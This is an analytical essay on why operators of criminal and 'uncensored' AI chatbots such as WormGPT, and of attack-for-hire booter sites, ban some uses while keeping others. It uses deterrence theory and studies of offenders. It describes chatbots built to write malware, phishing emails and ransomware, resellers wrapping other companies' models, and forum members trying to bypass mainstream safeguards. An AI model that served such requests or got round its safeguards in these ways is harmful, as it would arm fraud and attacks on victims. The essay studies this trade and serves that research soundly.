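# Why operators of permissive AI services adopt partial restrictions, and what this shows about deterrence

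## What partial restrictions are and what deterrence theory says about them

A permissive AI service is an AI product marketed as allowing requests that mainstream products refuse. Some of these services write malicious code, some play out sexual scenes in text, and some turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The large AI companies train their models to decline most such requests, and a market has grown up around the customers they turn away. Many operators of permissive services (the people, groups or companies that run them and set their rules) eventually ban some harmful uses, such as one kind of image or one subject, while still allowing others. Such a ban is a partial restriction.

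Partial restrictions are older than AI. Booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, often have terms that forbid some of the attacks their customers buy. Bulletproof hosting companies rent out servers, ignore abuse complaints and shield their customers from police, yet still turn some customers away. Ransomware groups, which lock up a victim's files and demand payment, have published lists of targets their partners must not attack.

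An obvious explanation for partial restrictions is that operators fear what will happen to them without such limits. Deterrence means giving up an act because of its expected consequences to oneself, rather than because one can't do it or thinks it wrong. An operator who stops offering images because a shutdown looks likely has been deterred. But if a server company has already shut off the image generator, the operator's later announcement of a ban on images is not evidence of deterrence, because the operator could no longer offer them.

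### Criminal, grey-market and mainstream operators

Criminal operators sell to people who plan crimes, and they advertise where those people gather. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes one such service, Kriminal, which offers access on a cybercrime network in five tiers, from free to $99 a month. Grey-market operators trade openly, under a brand name and at ordinary subscription prices, in material that larger companies refuse and that may or may not be legal. Mainstream operators run general products for a mass public and permit some things their rivals do not. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualised deepfakes of people without their consent. xAI may then have added limits, according to *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026), a comment on the affair by the British fact-checking charity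 Full Fact.

The grey market is the easiest to count. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched seven directories of AI tools and found 188 web applications, of which 52 ran on uncensored language models, meaning models without proper content filters or ethical safeguards. One of the 52, Muah.AI, reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. If all of them paid, revenue would be about $280,000 a month, enough for an operator to care about losing it.

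Partial restrictions need an operator to enforce them, and there is none when someone downloads and runs an open-weight model, a model whose files anyone can run without its maker's supervision. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 25 of those had more than a million downloads each. The count includes models that nobody markets as permissive. The most downloaded, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a general-purpose model that came without moderation. WYSU (2026) pointed out that people get such models from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are ordinary public websites, although a US congressman described the supply as a kind of black market. The closest equivalent to an operator here is the host, and Hugging Face acts only when a user reports a model. Partial restrictions can therefore apply to services and hosts, but not to copies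 already on people's computers.

### Certainty, severity and the price of a worse crime

Deterrence theory begins with the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria, who argued in 1764 that a certain punishment prevents more crime than a severe one. A small penalty that nobody escapes makes a stronger impression than a terrible one that leaves room for hope, according to Beccaria, in *Of Crimes and Punishments*. Two centuries later the economist Gary Becker turned the idea into a calculation. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In symbols, the expected utility of an offence is

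EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where Y is the gain, p the chance of conviction, f the punishment in money terms, and U the value the offender puts on money. Either a higher p or a higher f lowers the total.

This formula does not automatically favour certainty over severity. A fine of $1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction costs the offender $100 on average, and so does a fine of $500 with a one-in-five chance. Becker showed that the more certain fine deters better only if offenders enjoy risk. If they dislike risk, the larger, rarer fine deters better, and if they are indifferent to risk, the two deter equally. Beccaria favoured certainty because he thought people discount a danger they hope to escape. Whatever the reason, the evidence on how people behave leans towards certainty. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review for policymakers, concluded that deterrence frequently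 shapes behaviour and that the perceived certainty of punishment matters most.

Whether the threat of punishment deters operators of online services depends heavily on how likely they think punishment is. *Exploring the provision of online booter services* (Hutchings and Clayton, 2016) surveyed people who ran booters. The respondents gave no sign of worrying about the police, and many believed they were committing no crime. A ten-year maximum sentence does little to deter someone who thinks the chance of arrest is near zero.

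Becker's formula also suggests that a government could save money by catching few offenders and punishing them very harshly, since police and courts are expensive and a harsher sentence can look nearly free. The best-known argument against this comes from the economist George Stigler. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published in 1970) points out that offenders choose how much harm to do as well as whether to do any. A thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal five thousand. If the law executes people for a minor assault, it has no harsher penalty left to deter murder. Beccaria had already seen that when unequal crimes carry equal punishments, nothing deters people from the greater crime if it benefits them more.

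The thief in this example lacks marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a lesser harm rather than a worse one. This incentive exists only if the worse harm carries a greater expected punishment. Stigler's condition is that each increase in the size of an offence must add at least as much to the expected punishment as to the expected gain. Stigler observed that the state pursues larger crimes more tenaciously, so the chance of capture, and with it the expected punishment, can rise with the harm even where the sentence cannot.

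Laws that flatten the scale of penalties give some idea of how much this matters. Between 1993 and 1995, 24 American states passed "three strikes" laws, which impose very long terms on people with previous serious convictions. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, compared states over time and found 10–12 per cent more homicides in the short run where such laws applied and 23–29 per cent more in the long run. They suggest that a few offenders who already face the longest sentence kill victims and witnesses to avoid identification. These are state-level associations, and the long-run figure is large enough to suspect that other changes contributed to it. Iyengar found a similar pattern in California. According to *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, offenders eligible for a third strike became 9 percentage points more likely to commit violent crimes,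 and some moved their offending to neighbouring states with milder laws. This move is an example of displacement, in which offenders, users or operators go to another place, service or method after one becomes closed or restricted. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* uses sentencing data on American inmates over 50 years and reports less severe crimes where penalties rise more steeply with severity.

None of these studies concerns a business that sells a service, so extending their findings from robbers to website operators is an argument by analogy. Stigler gives a reason to think the analogy is good. He distinguishes offences that are a form of consumption, such as hitting a romantic rival, from those committed for income. A professional who offends for income weighs returns against costs much as people do in lawful trades, and an operator choosing which uses to keep selling is closer to that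 professional than most of the people in the homicide figures are.

### Offending less without stopping

Deterrence can work without ending an activity. In 1975 the criminologist Jack Gibbs distinguished absolute from restrictive deterrence, and *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* (2021), a systematic review of 34 studies, explains the difference. Absolute deterrence means that a person refrains from a crime altogether because of the risk of punishment. Restrictive deterrence means offending less often, less seriously or more carefully to lower that risk, so it applies only to people who have already offended. Bruce Jacobs, who interviewed street drug dealers, later divided restrictive deterrence into two types. In probabilistic restrictive deterrence, dealers make fewer sales, and in particularistic restrictive deterrence, they change how they sell to escape notice.

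The review gives the example of a dealer who sells cannabis but refuses to sell heroin because the penalty for cannabis is lighter. An operator can adopt a partial restriction in the same way, giving up the most punishable line of business and keeping the others. Becker's framework also covers this choice, since offenders substitute one offence for another as the relative penalties change.

Under Jacobs's distinction, an operator who responds to pressure shows restrictive deterrence whether it reduces the harm or hides it better. *Exploring Risk Avoidance Practices Among On-Demand Cybercrime-as-Service Operations* (2022) examined advertisements by 44 booter operators during a period of international police action and found that they adapted, for instance by changing how they preferred to communicate, but kept selling attacks. If a service stops mentioning some use, an outsider cannot tell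 straight away whether the use has ended or moved to a private channel.

### Excuses and moral lines

Offenders also draw lines that have nothing to do with risk. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) argued that juvenile delinquents accept most conventional morality and find ways round it, whereas many sociologists then thought delinquents lived by an opposing moral code. They based this partly on the sharp distinction delinquents made between people they could victimise and people they could not. A boy might steal, but not from friends, or vandalise buildings, but not a church of his own faith. Such rules make little sense for someone who thinks theft and vandalism are fine.

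They used the word "neutralisation" for an excuse that lets an offender feel blameless, and they listed five kinds. Offenders deny responsibility ("the user is responsible"), deny that anyone came to harm, claim the victim deserved it, attack the motives of their accusers, or appeal to a loyalty higher than the law.

It is doubtful that such excuses cause crime. In *What Have We Learned From Five Decades of Neutralization Research?*, Maruna and Copes (2005) found only mixed support for the theory and argued that researchers had used it to explain the wrong thing. People can hardly neutralise an act before they have committed it, so excuses should do more to explain why offenders continue or stop than why they start. This version of the theory fits operators well, because they run an ongoing service and have to justify continuing it whenever a new complaint arrives.

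In the booter survey, eight operators rated how appropriate it was to sell their service to anyone who wanted it, from 1 (totally inappropriate) to 10 (totally appropriate). The average was 7.75. For attacks on particular kinds of target, such as game servers or individual internet users, the averages were between 4.00 and 4.88. So these operators found selling the service in general more acceptable than particular attacks, and they went on selling. Eight answers prove little, but they make it plausible that some operators have real scruples, and that banning the worst use can work as a neutralisation, because it lets the operator think of whatever remains as acceptable.

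### A simple model of the operator's choice

The theory so far concerns punishment by the state. Operators also face other losses, many of them imposed by intermediaries, the companies an operator depends on, such as payment processors, app stores, hosts and domain registrars. A small model that includes both state punishment and these losses can show, for one use at a time, whether the operator does better to allow that use or ban it.

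Keeping the use earns revenue r. It also saves e, the cost of enforcing a ban with filters and moderators. Against that stand three expected losses. The use may raise the chance of legal punishment by d, and the punishment has size L, so the expected legal loss is dL. There is a chance q that an intermediary leaves because of the use, and the business it would take down with it has value V, so the expected loss is qV. Finally, some customers or partners may go elsewhere, at a cost of m. The operator bans the use when

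r + e < dL + qV + m

In an invented example, a service earns 100,000 a month, including 5,000 from a use that a payment processor dislikes. Policing a ban on that use would cost 1,000, so keeping the use is worth 6,000. The operator sees a 10 per cent chance of losing a month's revenue over it, an expected loss of 10,000, and so bans it. If the use earned 60,000 of the 100,000, keeping it would be worth 61,000, and the operator would allow it despite the same threat. The chance of losing a month's revenue would have to exceed 61 per cent for a ban to make financial sense, compared with 6 per cent for the smaller use.

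An operator may ban a use under two pressures when neither alone would be enough. Suppose the small use discussed earlier involves no processor but carries a 1 per cent chance of a legal penalty worth 400,000. The expected loss is 4,000, and the operator still allows the use. If partners worth 3,000 a month also threaten to leave, the total reaches 7,000 and the operator bans it. Both pressures were necessary, so an explanation that credits only the later one is incomplete.

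The model simplifies by assuming that operators know these quantities. In fact they guess, and their guesses about arrest may be far too low. The model also treats a 10 per cent chance of losing 100,000 as equal to a sure loss of 10,000. By Becker's reasoning, the sure loss deters an operator who enjoys risk more than the gamble does, so a processor that reliably freezes accounts for a week could deter such an operator more than one that very occasionally closes them permanently.

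Three consequences follow.

The term dL measures only the expected punishment that a particular use adds. It is close to zero for an operator whom the police are already hunting and who can expect the longest sentence either way, so that operator has little legal motive to ban the use. Stigler's thief is in the same position. The ransomware group ALPHV offers a comparison, since it withdrew rules protecting certain victims after police acted against it. Stigler's remark about tenacity limits the prediction, however, because an attack on a hospital may bring more investigators even when it cannot lengthen the sentence.

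Intermediaries can get operators to restrict minor uses but rarely core ones. Their influence depends on how much business the operator would keep by complying. An operator that earns all its revenue from one harmful use would lose that revenue whether it banned the use or lost its payment processor, so it will look for another processor. By the arithmetic above, a near-certain threat can get an operator to restrict a use that brings in most of its revenue, but few intermediaries make threats that firm.

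A stated rule appears in an operator's terms or announcements but is not enforced through filters, removals or expulsions. It costs almost nothing, because the operator keeps r and never pays e. Stating a ban is therefore worthwhile if it makes a payment processor or prosecutor even slightly less likely to act against the service. Operators can be expected to announce far more bans than they enforce, so a new clause in the terms of service is weak evidence that anything has changed.

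### Rival explanations and four tests

Deterrence has competitors, and most of them predict some partial restrictions too.

Sykes and Matza would lead one to expect that operators restrict certain uses because they find them morally repugnant. WormGPT, a chatbot whose maker sold it to criminals, came to refuse several topics, and revulsion may explain some of these refusals.

Legal cover is a more calculating motive. Ordinary chatbot companies use their terms this way. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) notes that terms let a company protect itself if something goes wrong and a user has broken them. A ban adopted for this reason is meant to shift blame onto the user rather than to stop the use. Legal cover is related to deterrence because it is a response to legal risk, but it changes the operator's paperwork without changing the conduct it bans.

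An operator may also ban something to attract publicity or improve its reputation. This motive is also hard to separate from deterrence, because fear of losing customers is part of m and hope of gaining them is not, but the two can look identical from outside.

Running costs are an easily overlooked explanation for partial restrictions. One booter operator told Hutchings and Clayton about removing a whole class of attack because it used a lot of server capacity and hardly anyone used it. A researcher who saw only the reduced list of attacks might have mistaken the removal for restraint.

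Four tests help separate these motives in a particular case, because each explanation implies a different pattern of results. The first is timing, or whether the ban came before or after each pressure. The second is scope, or how closely the ban matches what the source of the pressure objected to. The third is enforcement, or whether the operator backs the rule with filters, removals or expulsions. The fourth is persistence, or whether the ban survives once the pressure lifts.

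| Explanation | Timing | Scope | Enforcement | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Soon after a threat or a loss | The uses that drew the threat | As much as the threatening party can check | Weakens when the threat fades |
| Moral limits | At launch, or when the operator learns of a harm | Uses the operator finds repugnant, whoever else objects | Holds even where nobody is looking | Lasts |
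| Legal cover | At launch, or on a lawyer's advice | Broad and in standard wording | Little or none | Lasts, because it costs nothing |
| Publicity | Around press coverage | Uses that make headlines | Enough for an announcement | Enforcement lapses as attention moves on |
| Running costs | When a use becomes expensive or unpopular | Costly uses, harmful or not | Complete, since the feature disappears | Until the costs fall |

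Stibbe, Ruiter and colleagues (2025) had posted fake advertisements for stolen account credentials on a hacker forum, some warning that the accounts were monitored, when police unexpectedly moved against an illicit marketplace. The forum's administrators began removing more of the high-risk posts, and then the removals slowed. The researchers interpret this as administrators adapting their moderation to an outside threat, and the timing and persistence of the removals match the first row of the table. The scope test gives a less favorable result, because the administrators removed talk that made the forum look dangerous while trade in stolen accounts remained the forum's business.

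The tests also have limits. An operator who sees a competitor arrested may act before coming under any direct pressure, and the ban will then look spontaneous. Press stories, regulators' letters and processors' warnings tend to arrive within the same few weeks, which makes it hard to establish their order and even harder to separate their effects. Researchers often can't observe whether a ban would last without the pressure, because the service closes or the pressure never lifts. A ban can also outlast its cause through inertia, which would look like a matter of principle.

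Operators' own explanations are also unreliable, because they serve the operators' interests, which change with the audience. A criminal seller may blame a payment company when explaining a ban to customers and claim a moral objection when talking to a journalist. Hutchings and Clayton reached 51 booter sites with invitations and received 13 responses, and they suspected that some respondents took part to excuse themselves. They also could not establish whether the excuses came before or after the offending. The tests use what operators did and when they did it. This evidence can show that a ban fits one motive better than another, but not that the motive was the only one or that the operator would have kept offering the banned use if nobody had complained.

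## WormGPT: a criminal chatbot that began to refuse requests

In the summer of 2023, the developer of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, said he had stopped it from helping with certain crimes. It had been on sale for about six weeks, and it closed almost as soon as his statement was published.

### Launch, press coverage and closure

A seller who called himself Last announced WormGPT in March 2023 on HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum that had already banned adverts for booters. The chatbot ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model from 2021, which Last said his team had trained further on malware. He put it on sale on 28 June as an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". *Hype vs. Reality*, a study of criminal forums by Sancho and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro, reports that a subscription cost €100 a month or €550 a year,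 and a private installation €5,000. Last promised customers everything "blackhat", the forum word for criminal hacking, but disclaimed responsibility if they did something bad with it.

In July he began advertising on Exploit, a Russian-speaking forum with a more serious criminal membership. The same month, the security firm SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, a fraud known as business email compromise, and called the result remarkably persuasive. *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* (Baron and Wojtyla, 2024) reports that more than 100 news sites then covered the chatbot. At the end of July the sellers complained on their Telegram channel that the press had misrepresented them. They wrote "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" and said the channel's earlier name, "blackhatgpt", was a joke.

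On 8 August the journalist Brian Krebs identified Last as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, by following old account names from HackForums to social media. In an interview, Morais told Krebs on Security (2023) that roughly 200 customers had paid, that he had done only about a third of the work, and that in recent weeks the team had begun blocking requests about murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child sexual abuse material, ransomware and financial crime. He said business email compromise was still possible, but that limits the team had already added usually made the answers incomplete. He wanted people to see WormGPT as uncensored rather than blackhat.

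Last ended the project that day or the next. The sellers blamed media attention. Márquez reports in *Cybercriminals Are Selling Unfiltered AI Models* that they also stressed that they wanted to stay anonymous and avoid legal trouble.

### Bans that left the main product alone

The bans came after SlashNext's test and during the press coverage. Nobody has reported any police action against WormGPT that early, so fear of an arrest already under way cannot explain them. A developer who objected on principle to kidnapping or child abuse could have blocked both at launch, when he was offering help with all sorts of illegal activity. He may not have thought about such requests until customers made them, and Krebs describes customers trying to produce ransomware and phishing scams. That could explain why he banned kidnapping late, but it is a poor explanation for the late ban on ransomware, an obvious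 request to make of a chatbot sold for writing malware.

Most of the banned subjects also had little to do with the business. Few people probably subscribed to a malware-writing chatbot for advice on drug trafficking, so refusing such requests would have cost almost no revenue. A strict ban on ransomware or financial crime would have hurt sales, since many of the customers on these forums make their money that way. But Last did not ban malware in general, so a customer who was refused ransomware could apparently still ask for a program that stole passwords. In late July, while the team was supposedly adding its limits, he told a forum member that WormGPT's malware was almost certain to get past most antivirus programs, and he made a similar promise on Exploit.

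Nobody outside the team seems to have checked whether the filters worked. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) paid for WormGPT for *Malla*, their study of malicious services built on language models, but never received access. Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* reports that the team had not required a login, so after a customer published the interface's address on 21 July, anyone with the address could use the chatbot free. A team that neglected to protect its own income may not have built careful filters. By Morais's own account, the block on business email compromise, the one use that SlashNext had publicised, was only partial.

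The service closed within weeks of adopting the bans, so it is impossible to tell whether they would have lasted. The rest of the evidence suggests that press attention prompted them, but it does not show whether Last feared for his reputation or feared the police. Revulsion may still explain the bans on kidnapping and child abuse.

### Was there much to restrict?

One objection to treating this as restraint is that WormGPT was a poor product that depended on publicity. Morais told Krebs that only its large dataset set it apart from other uncensored AI. In the farewell letter, Last called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said that anyone could get equal or better results elsewhere. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) take such admissions seriously in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. They collected 97,895 AI-related threads posted on cybercrime forums from November 2022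 to December 2025 and read 3,203 of them closely. Discussion of criminal chatbots was mostly requests for free access, speculation and complaints that the code did not work. They saw no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with these tools.

The case against WormGPT is a little weaker than that suggests. Buyers praised it in its sales thread, though sales threads attract friendly reviews. Sancho and Ciancaglini think it was probably the only genuine custom model advertised on HackForums, where rivals were likely to be ChatGPT under another name. Hughes and colleagues also warn that people who use such tools successfully have little reason to say so in public. The man who wrote the farewell letter had just been named in the press, so he had good reason to describe his product as harmless.

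Lin and colleagues traced two cryptocurrency wallets that WormGPT used and found 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. All of them arrived after the publicity had begun, as one would expect if press coverage was driving sales, but there are no figures for the first three weeks of sales to compare them with. A reader commenting under Krebs's article argued that Last would have given up long before if frightened journalists had not kept sending him customers.

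If the chatbot was weak, its seller lost very little by banning requests such as writing ransomware, because the ransomware would have been bad anyway.

The new label was probably marketing, but it is less clear that the bans were. "Uncensored" appeals to a much larger public than "blackhat", including people with lawful reasons to dislike refusals, and Morais spoke of a bright future in legitimate security work. Bans are a strange thing to advertise to people who want a chatbot without them. Last's revised advert on HackForums still promised a chatbot "without limits", but he gave the list of forbidden subjects to a journalist. The restrictions were therefore probably aimed at people outside the forum.

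Last's excuses also changed with the audience, and they included most of those that Sykes and Matza listed for delinquents. At launch he denied responsibility for what customers did. Later he attacked the press, told Krebs that he maintained the service to help the community rather than for money, and finally denied that it did anything special. These excuses were enough to keep him selling through a month of hostile coverage, until the coverage named him.

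### Exposure and the arrest that followed

Headlines about WormGPT led to a new label and a list of bans, whereas Krebs's article naming the seller led to closure within about a day. Becker's formula gives a plausible reason. Bad press about an anonymous seller barely changes the chance of conviction, and it may increase sales. Once the seller's name is public, the police no longer have to find out who he is, so Krebs could make punishment look much more likely even though he had no power to impose it.

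The closure has other possible explanations. Sophos, another security company, says only that the developers were "ostensibly" alarmed by the media attention. Oddly, a seller who cared so much about anonymity chatted with a reporter over Instagram and called himself "an open book". Perhaps he expected a friendlier article. Outpost24 also suggests that Last may already have sold the project to its programmer, known as Darkstux. On 15 July Last said that the developer was thinking of buying it, and a separate Telegram channel controlled by Darkstux appeared soon after. Both men's channels closed on the same day in August, so the exposure of one seems to have frightened the other.

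Customers kept paying for WormGPT after it officially closed. The last payment that Lin and colleagues recorded reached the wallets five weeks after the closure. In July, Last had warned that every website using the name belonged to resellers or scammers, so the late payments may have gone to someone else. Websites selling WormGPT were still up in June 2024.

Portuguese police later arrested a young suspect in the north of the country and seized the system's computers in an operation named "Neural Kill Switch", RTP Madeira reported. On 12 November 2025 prosecutors charged a defendant, whom they did not name, with three counts of computer sabotage. The Ministério Público's announcement, *Sabotagem informática* (2025), covers WormGPT and two earlier programs, and prosecutors want the defendant to forfeit €24,290. The case number suggests that they opened the file in 2024, after the service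 had closed. The charges are not a finding of guilt, but they show that the relabelling gave little legal protection. Prosecutors based them on producing, advertising and distributing the programs, and their announcement does not mention any banned subjects.

### The name without the seller

On 9 August 2023 a seller was already offering Evil-GPT for $10 as the alternative to WormGPT. Several other imitators had appeared in July, and one of their sellers, CanadianKingpin12, began deleting all traces of his adverts on 3 August, five days before Krebs published his article. His reason is unknown. He may have expected trouble, or collected enough money for chatbots that never worked.

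Some of the imitators refused criminal requests. Baron and Wojtyla explain that users got replies such as "I'm unable to perform illegal activities" because the sellers had renamed ChatGPT and failed to remove OpenAI's limits. Counting refusals would therefore wrongly suggest that these operators had chosen to restrict their services.

Later chatbots called WormGPT ran on other companies' models. A user called xzin0vich offered one on Telegram in October 2024, and another called keanu offered one in February 2025. Researchers at Cato Networks, a security company, found that xzin0vich's version ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and keanu's on Grok, which has its own usage rules. Information Security Buzz reports that both readily produced phishing emails. It also mentions the only restriction keanu is known to have added, an instruction meant to stop the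 chatbot from revealing how he had set it up. This restriction protected his trade secret rather than potential victims.

In September 2025 another service, WormGPT 4, went on sale at $50 a month or $220 for life under the slogan "AI without boundaries". Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, asked it for ransomware, one of the subjects banned in 2023, and got a working script and a ransom note. *WormGPT* (SOCRadar, 2026), a history of the brand published in April, describes buying access to a chatbot from one of the public websites that use the name. That chatbot refused no requests, including those for malware, a phishing page and ransomware, although the ransomware hardly worked.

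None of these accounts mentions an operator banning a subject. Nearly all were written by security companies, which sell protection and so may exaggerate how dangerous the chatbots are. But the companies had less reason to leave out a list of banned subjects, which would have made a good story. The bans of 2023 were therefore probably peculiar to Last's team and ended with it.

It is less clear whether exposure made the whole team quit. Last stopped selling WormGPT under that name, but a website that promoted Darkstux's version in July 2023 had the same address as one still selling subscriptions years later. SOCRadar found no verifiable link between the later site and the original developer, and web addresses can change owners. In February 2026 someone posted what they said was the later site's customer database, with more than 19,000 users. If the figure is right, the brand attracted far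 more people after its inventor left than the 200 he had claimed.

### Limits imposed from outside

Across the wider market, sellers lost services more often because of their suppliers than because they changed their minds. Of the nine services that Lin and colleagues managed to obtain, only four still worked in March 2024, and none of the five closures was a case of deterrence. Three services stopped working because OpenAI retired the older models they depended on, a routine decision about its own products, and the other two disappeared when their websites shut down.

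Platforms that hosted chatbots often did not enforce their own rules. The same researchers found 198 free malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two sites where users publish their own bots, and told both companies. Months later, 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available, as were 87 of the 125 on Poe, whose terms forbade illegal activity throughout.

Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussion of chatbots built for criminals had fallen since early 2024, as members turned to bypassing the safeguards of mainstream models and then, when those methods kept failing, to running open-weight models on their own computers. When they extended their data to July 2026, they found that members were mostly using ordinary coding assistants. But Ticong (2026), in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, reported in August that the security company Trellix had found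 another uncensored service for criminals.

Legal action can go further than a journalist can. EvilTokens, an AI service that helped criminals exploit hacked email accounts, charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month. In September 2026, Microsoft obtained a US court order and took the service's infrastructure offline, and British police arrested two alleged operators (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*). Police released both men on bail while the investigation continued. But a court order against one service does not stop others from copying its name, and WormGPT's imitators began advertising within a day.

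## Attack-for-hire websites and their terms of service

Booters, or attack-for-hire websites, had rules against misuse years before WormGPT's seller announced his, and researchers have measured how the trade responded to action by payment companies, a forum's ban, police warnings and seizures. A customer buys a subscription and names a target, and the operator's servers flood it with traffic until its connection fails. The word "booter" comes from "booting" a rival out of an online game. Operators prefer "stresser", which implies that customers are testing the resilience of their own equipment.

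Attack-for-hire websites, or booters, have prices starting at a few dollars, or about $20 for a month of unlimited use, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), a study of police action against them. Attacks typically last five to ten minutes and can disconnect a home or an unprotected server, but rarely a major website. Teenagers have used booters to interrupt online school exams. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2016) examined records from three booters with more than 6,000 paying subscribers in total, who had launched over 600,000 attacks, mostly on home connections and game servers.

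### Permission clauses, logs and blocked targets

Attack-for-hire websites, or booters, usually have a clause that lets customers attack only networks they own or have permission to test. US prosecutors charged six men over booters in December 2022, and Krebs on Security reported that all of their sites had wordy agreements of this kind. John Dobbs, who ran IPStresser, one of the most popular booters, required a digital signature rather than just a ticked box.

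This permission clause is much broader than WormGPT's list of forbidden subjects. Hutchings and Clayton concluded from their survey that customers mainly attacked systems they did not own, so strictly enforcing it would have ended most of the business. An operator has good reason to state such a rule but little reason to enforce it.

Operators also keep logs, and some present this as cooperation with the police. One respondent told Hutchings and Clayton that he would hand his logs over on request because he had "nothing to hide". Logs restrain customers only if someone reads them. Allison Nixon, chief research officer at the security company Unit 221B, told Krebs on Security (2023) that operators keep logs to bargain with after an arrest. But after police seized dozens of booters in December 2022, many operators erased their logs before reopening.

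There is little evidence that booters block targets, that is, refuse to attack certain addresses no matter who asks. None of the operators in the survey mentioned keeping a list of blocked addresses. One said that it was not for him to decide whether a customer's target was illegal and that he had no way to tell. Another thought it "dumb" to distinguish between networks, since any attack on someone else's network should be illegal. The records of three booters that Karami and colleagues examined include a small number of attacks on government, media and police websites. If these booters blocked any targets, they did not block the ones most likely to attract investigators.

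### What the operators believed

In the summer of 2014, Hutchings and Clayton tried to reach everyone who ran a booter. They found 63 sites through search engines, existing lists and criminal forums, and opened an account on each. Twelve sites were offline or offered no means of contact, so the researchers invited the operators of the other 51, mainly through the sites' own contact forms. They had randomly assigned each site to an online questionnaire or a live interview, and later offered each group the other option. They received 13 responses, 11 by questionnaire and two by interview. Two of the 13 came from people who apparently ran the same site.

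A response rate of a quarter is high for active offenders, but 13 volunteers cannot represent the whole trade. Most questions received ten answers or fewer. Of the ten respondents who described themselves, nine were aged 16 to 24 and eight were students.

Eight respondents gave network testing as their main motive, and several added that their service made the internet safer. Others blamed the customer, accused hosting companies of failing to protect their clients, or suggested that the authorities ban pornography first. Neutralisation theory predicts such excuses. One man was more candid, writing that his site tried to attract legitimate customers, "but we know where the money comes from". Six mentioned money as a reason for running the service, and the researchers estimated that a typical site took in between $3,700 and $5,400 a month, counting only the cheapest subscriptions.

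Several operators seem to have sincerely misunderstood the law. Five of the nine who answered believed that running a booter was legal where they lived, and three did not know. Two thought their terms protected them, and one of these added that a lawyer had reviewed the terms and found them sound. Dobbs was more confident of this. He told a journalist in 2015 that his terms shielded him from certain legal consequences, and told Krebs in 2020 that liability lay with the user. He had registered the business with the state of Hawaii in his own name and at his real address, which is hard to explain unless he believed what he said.

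Only one respondent described changing his rules. When he and a friend started their site, it did not prohibit attacks on other people's networks. After abuse reports arrived, many of them within the previous six months, he wrote in several places on the site that customers needed explicit permission from the owners of the equipment. He also said he thought such attacks were wrong.

The rule's timing fits a response to complaints, and its scope matches what people were complaining about. His only comment on enforcement was that he and his friend did their best to handle the abuse, and he did not mention checking who owned a target. His moral objection may have been real, but the rule looks more like legal cover, because it let him answer each complaint by pointing to a customer who had broken it.

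### Terms of service in court

It was unclear for years whether permission clauses worked, because few operators had faced a court. Several pleaded guilty, so the US government's central claim, that running a booter breaks computer crime law, was not properly tested until September 2021. Matthew Gatrel of Illinois had admitted to FBI agents that he ran two booter services, but he chose to go to trial. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Illinois Man Sentenced to 2 Years in Federal Prison*, the trial lasted nine days. The jury convicted him on all three counts, and the judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison.

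Gatrel's case shows why blaming the user is a weak defence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, his customers chose the victims, but his own servers launched the attacks. A booter operator is therefore in a worse position than someone who sells a program and never learns what the buyer does with it. One jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and Dobbs pleaded not guilty in January 2023 to charges of aiding and abetting computer intrusions.

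Prosecutors have also addressed the disclaimers directly. Security Boulevard's *Operation PowerOFF* (2022) reports that in the December 2022 cases, the Justice Department said the disclaimers usually ignored what most booters rely on to work. In May 2025, an affidavit supporting the seizure of nine more domains cited "thousands of communications" between operators and customers. Legal Newsline quotes the affidavit's conclusion that both sides knew the customers were not attacking their own computers. Such evidence can make a permission clause count against the operator, because it suggests that the clause was a pretence from the start.

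Nixon advised operators that a booter could be legal only if it verified that customers owned their targets, whatever the wording on its site. On her account, a booter that enforced such a rule would lose most of its customers.

Terms also seem to have had no influence on which booters the police targeted. In 2018 the FBI identified at least 60 and seized 15. According to Krebs on Security (2018), agents had managed to launch powerful attacks on the FBI's own test sites with those 15. In 2022 researchers working with the police ranked booters by their daily number of attacks so that officers could target the largest. An operator could have lowered the risk by running a smaller or less effective service.

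Restraint doesn't seem to shorten operators' prison sentences either. One operator of LizardStresser, a booter notorious for its links to attacks on gaming networks, received three months after pleading guilty and cooperating. Sergiy Usatyuk, whose services launched millions of attacks, received 13 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Operator of Illegal Booter Services Sentenced*. Krebs on Security (2022) described sentences in such cases as wildly varying. In these examples, the clearest way to get a shorter sentence was to help investigators after an arrest, which gives operators no reason to ban the worst attacks beforehand.

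### PayPal, HackForums and the police adverts

Operators worried far more about payment problems than about the law. Seven of the survey's respondents had changed how they took payments, and six reported difficulty with PayPal, their preferred method. One changed his PayPal email address every week. Their complaints date from July to September 2014, just after Karami and colleagues had begun reporting booters to PayPal, so those reports may have caused some of the trouble.

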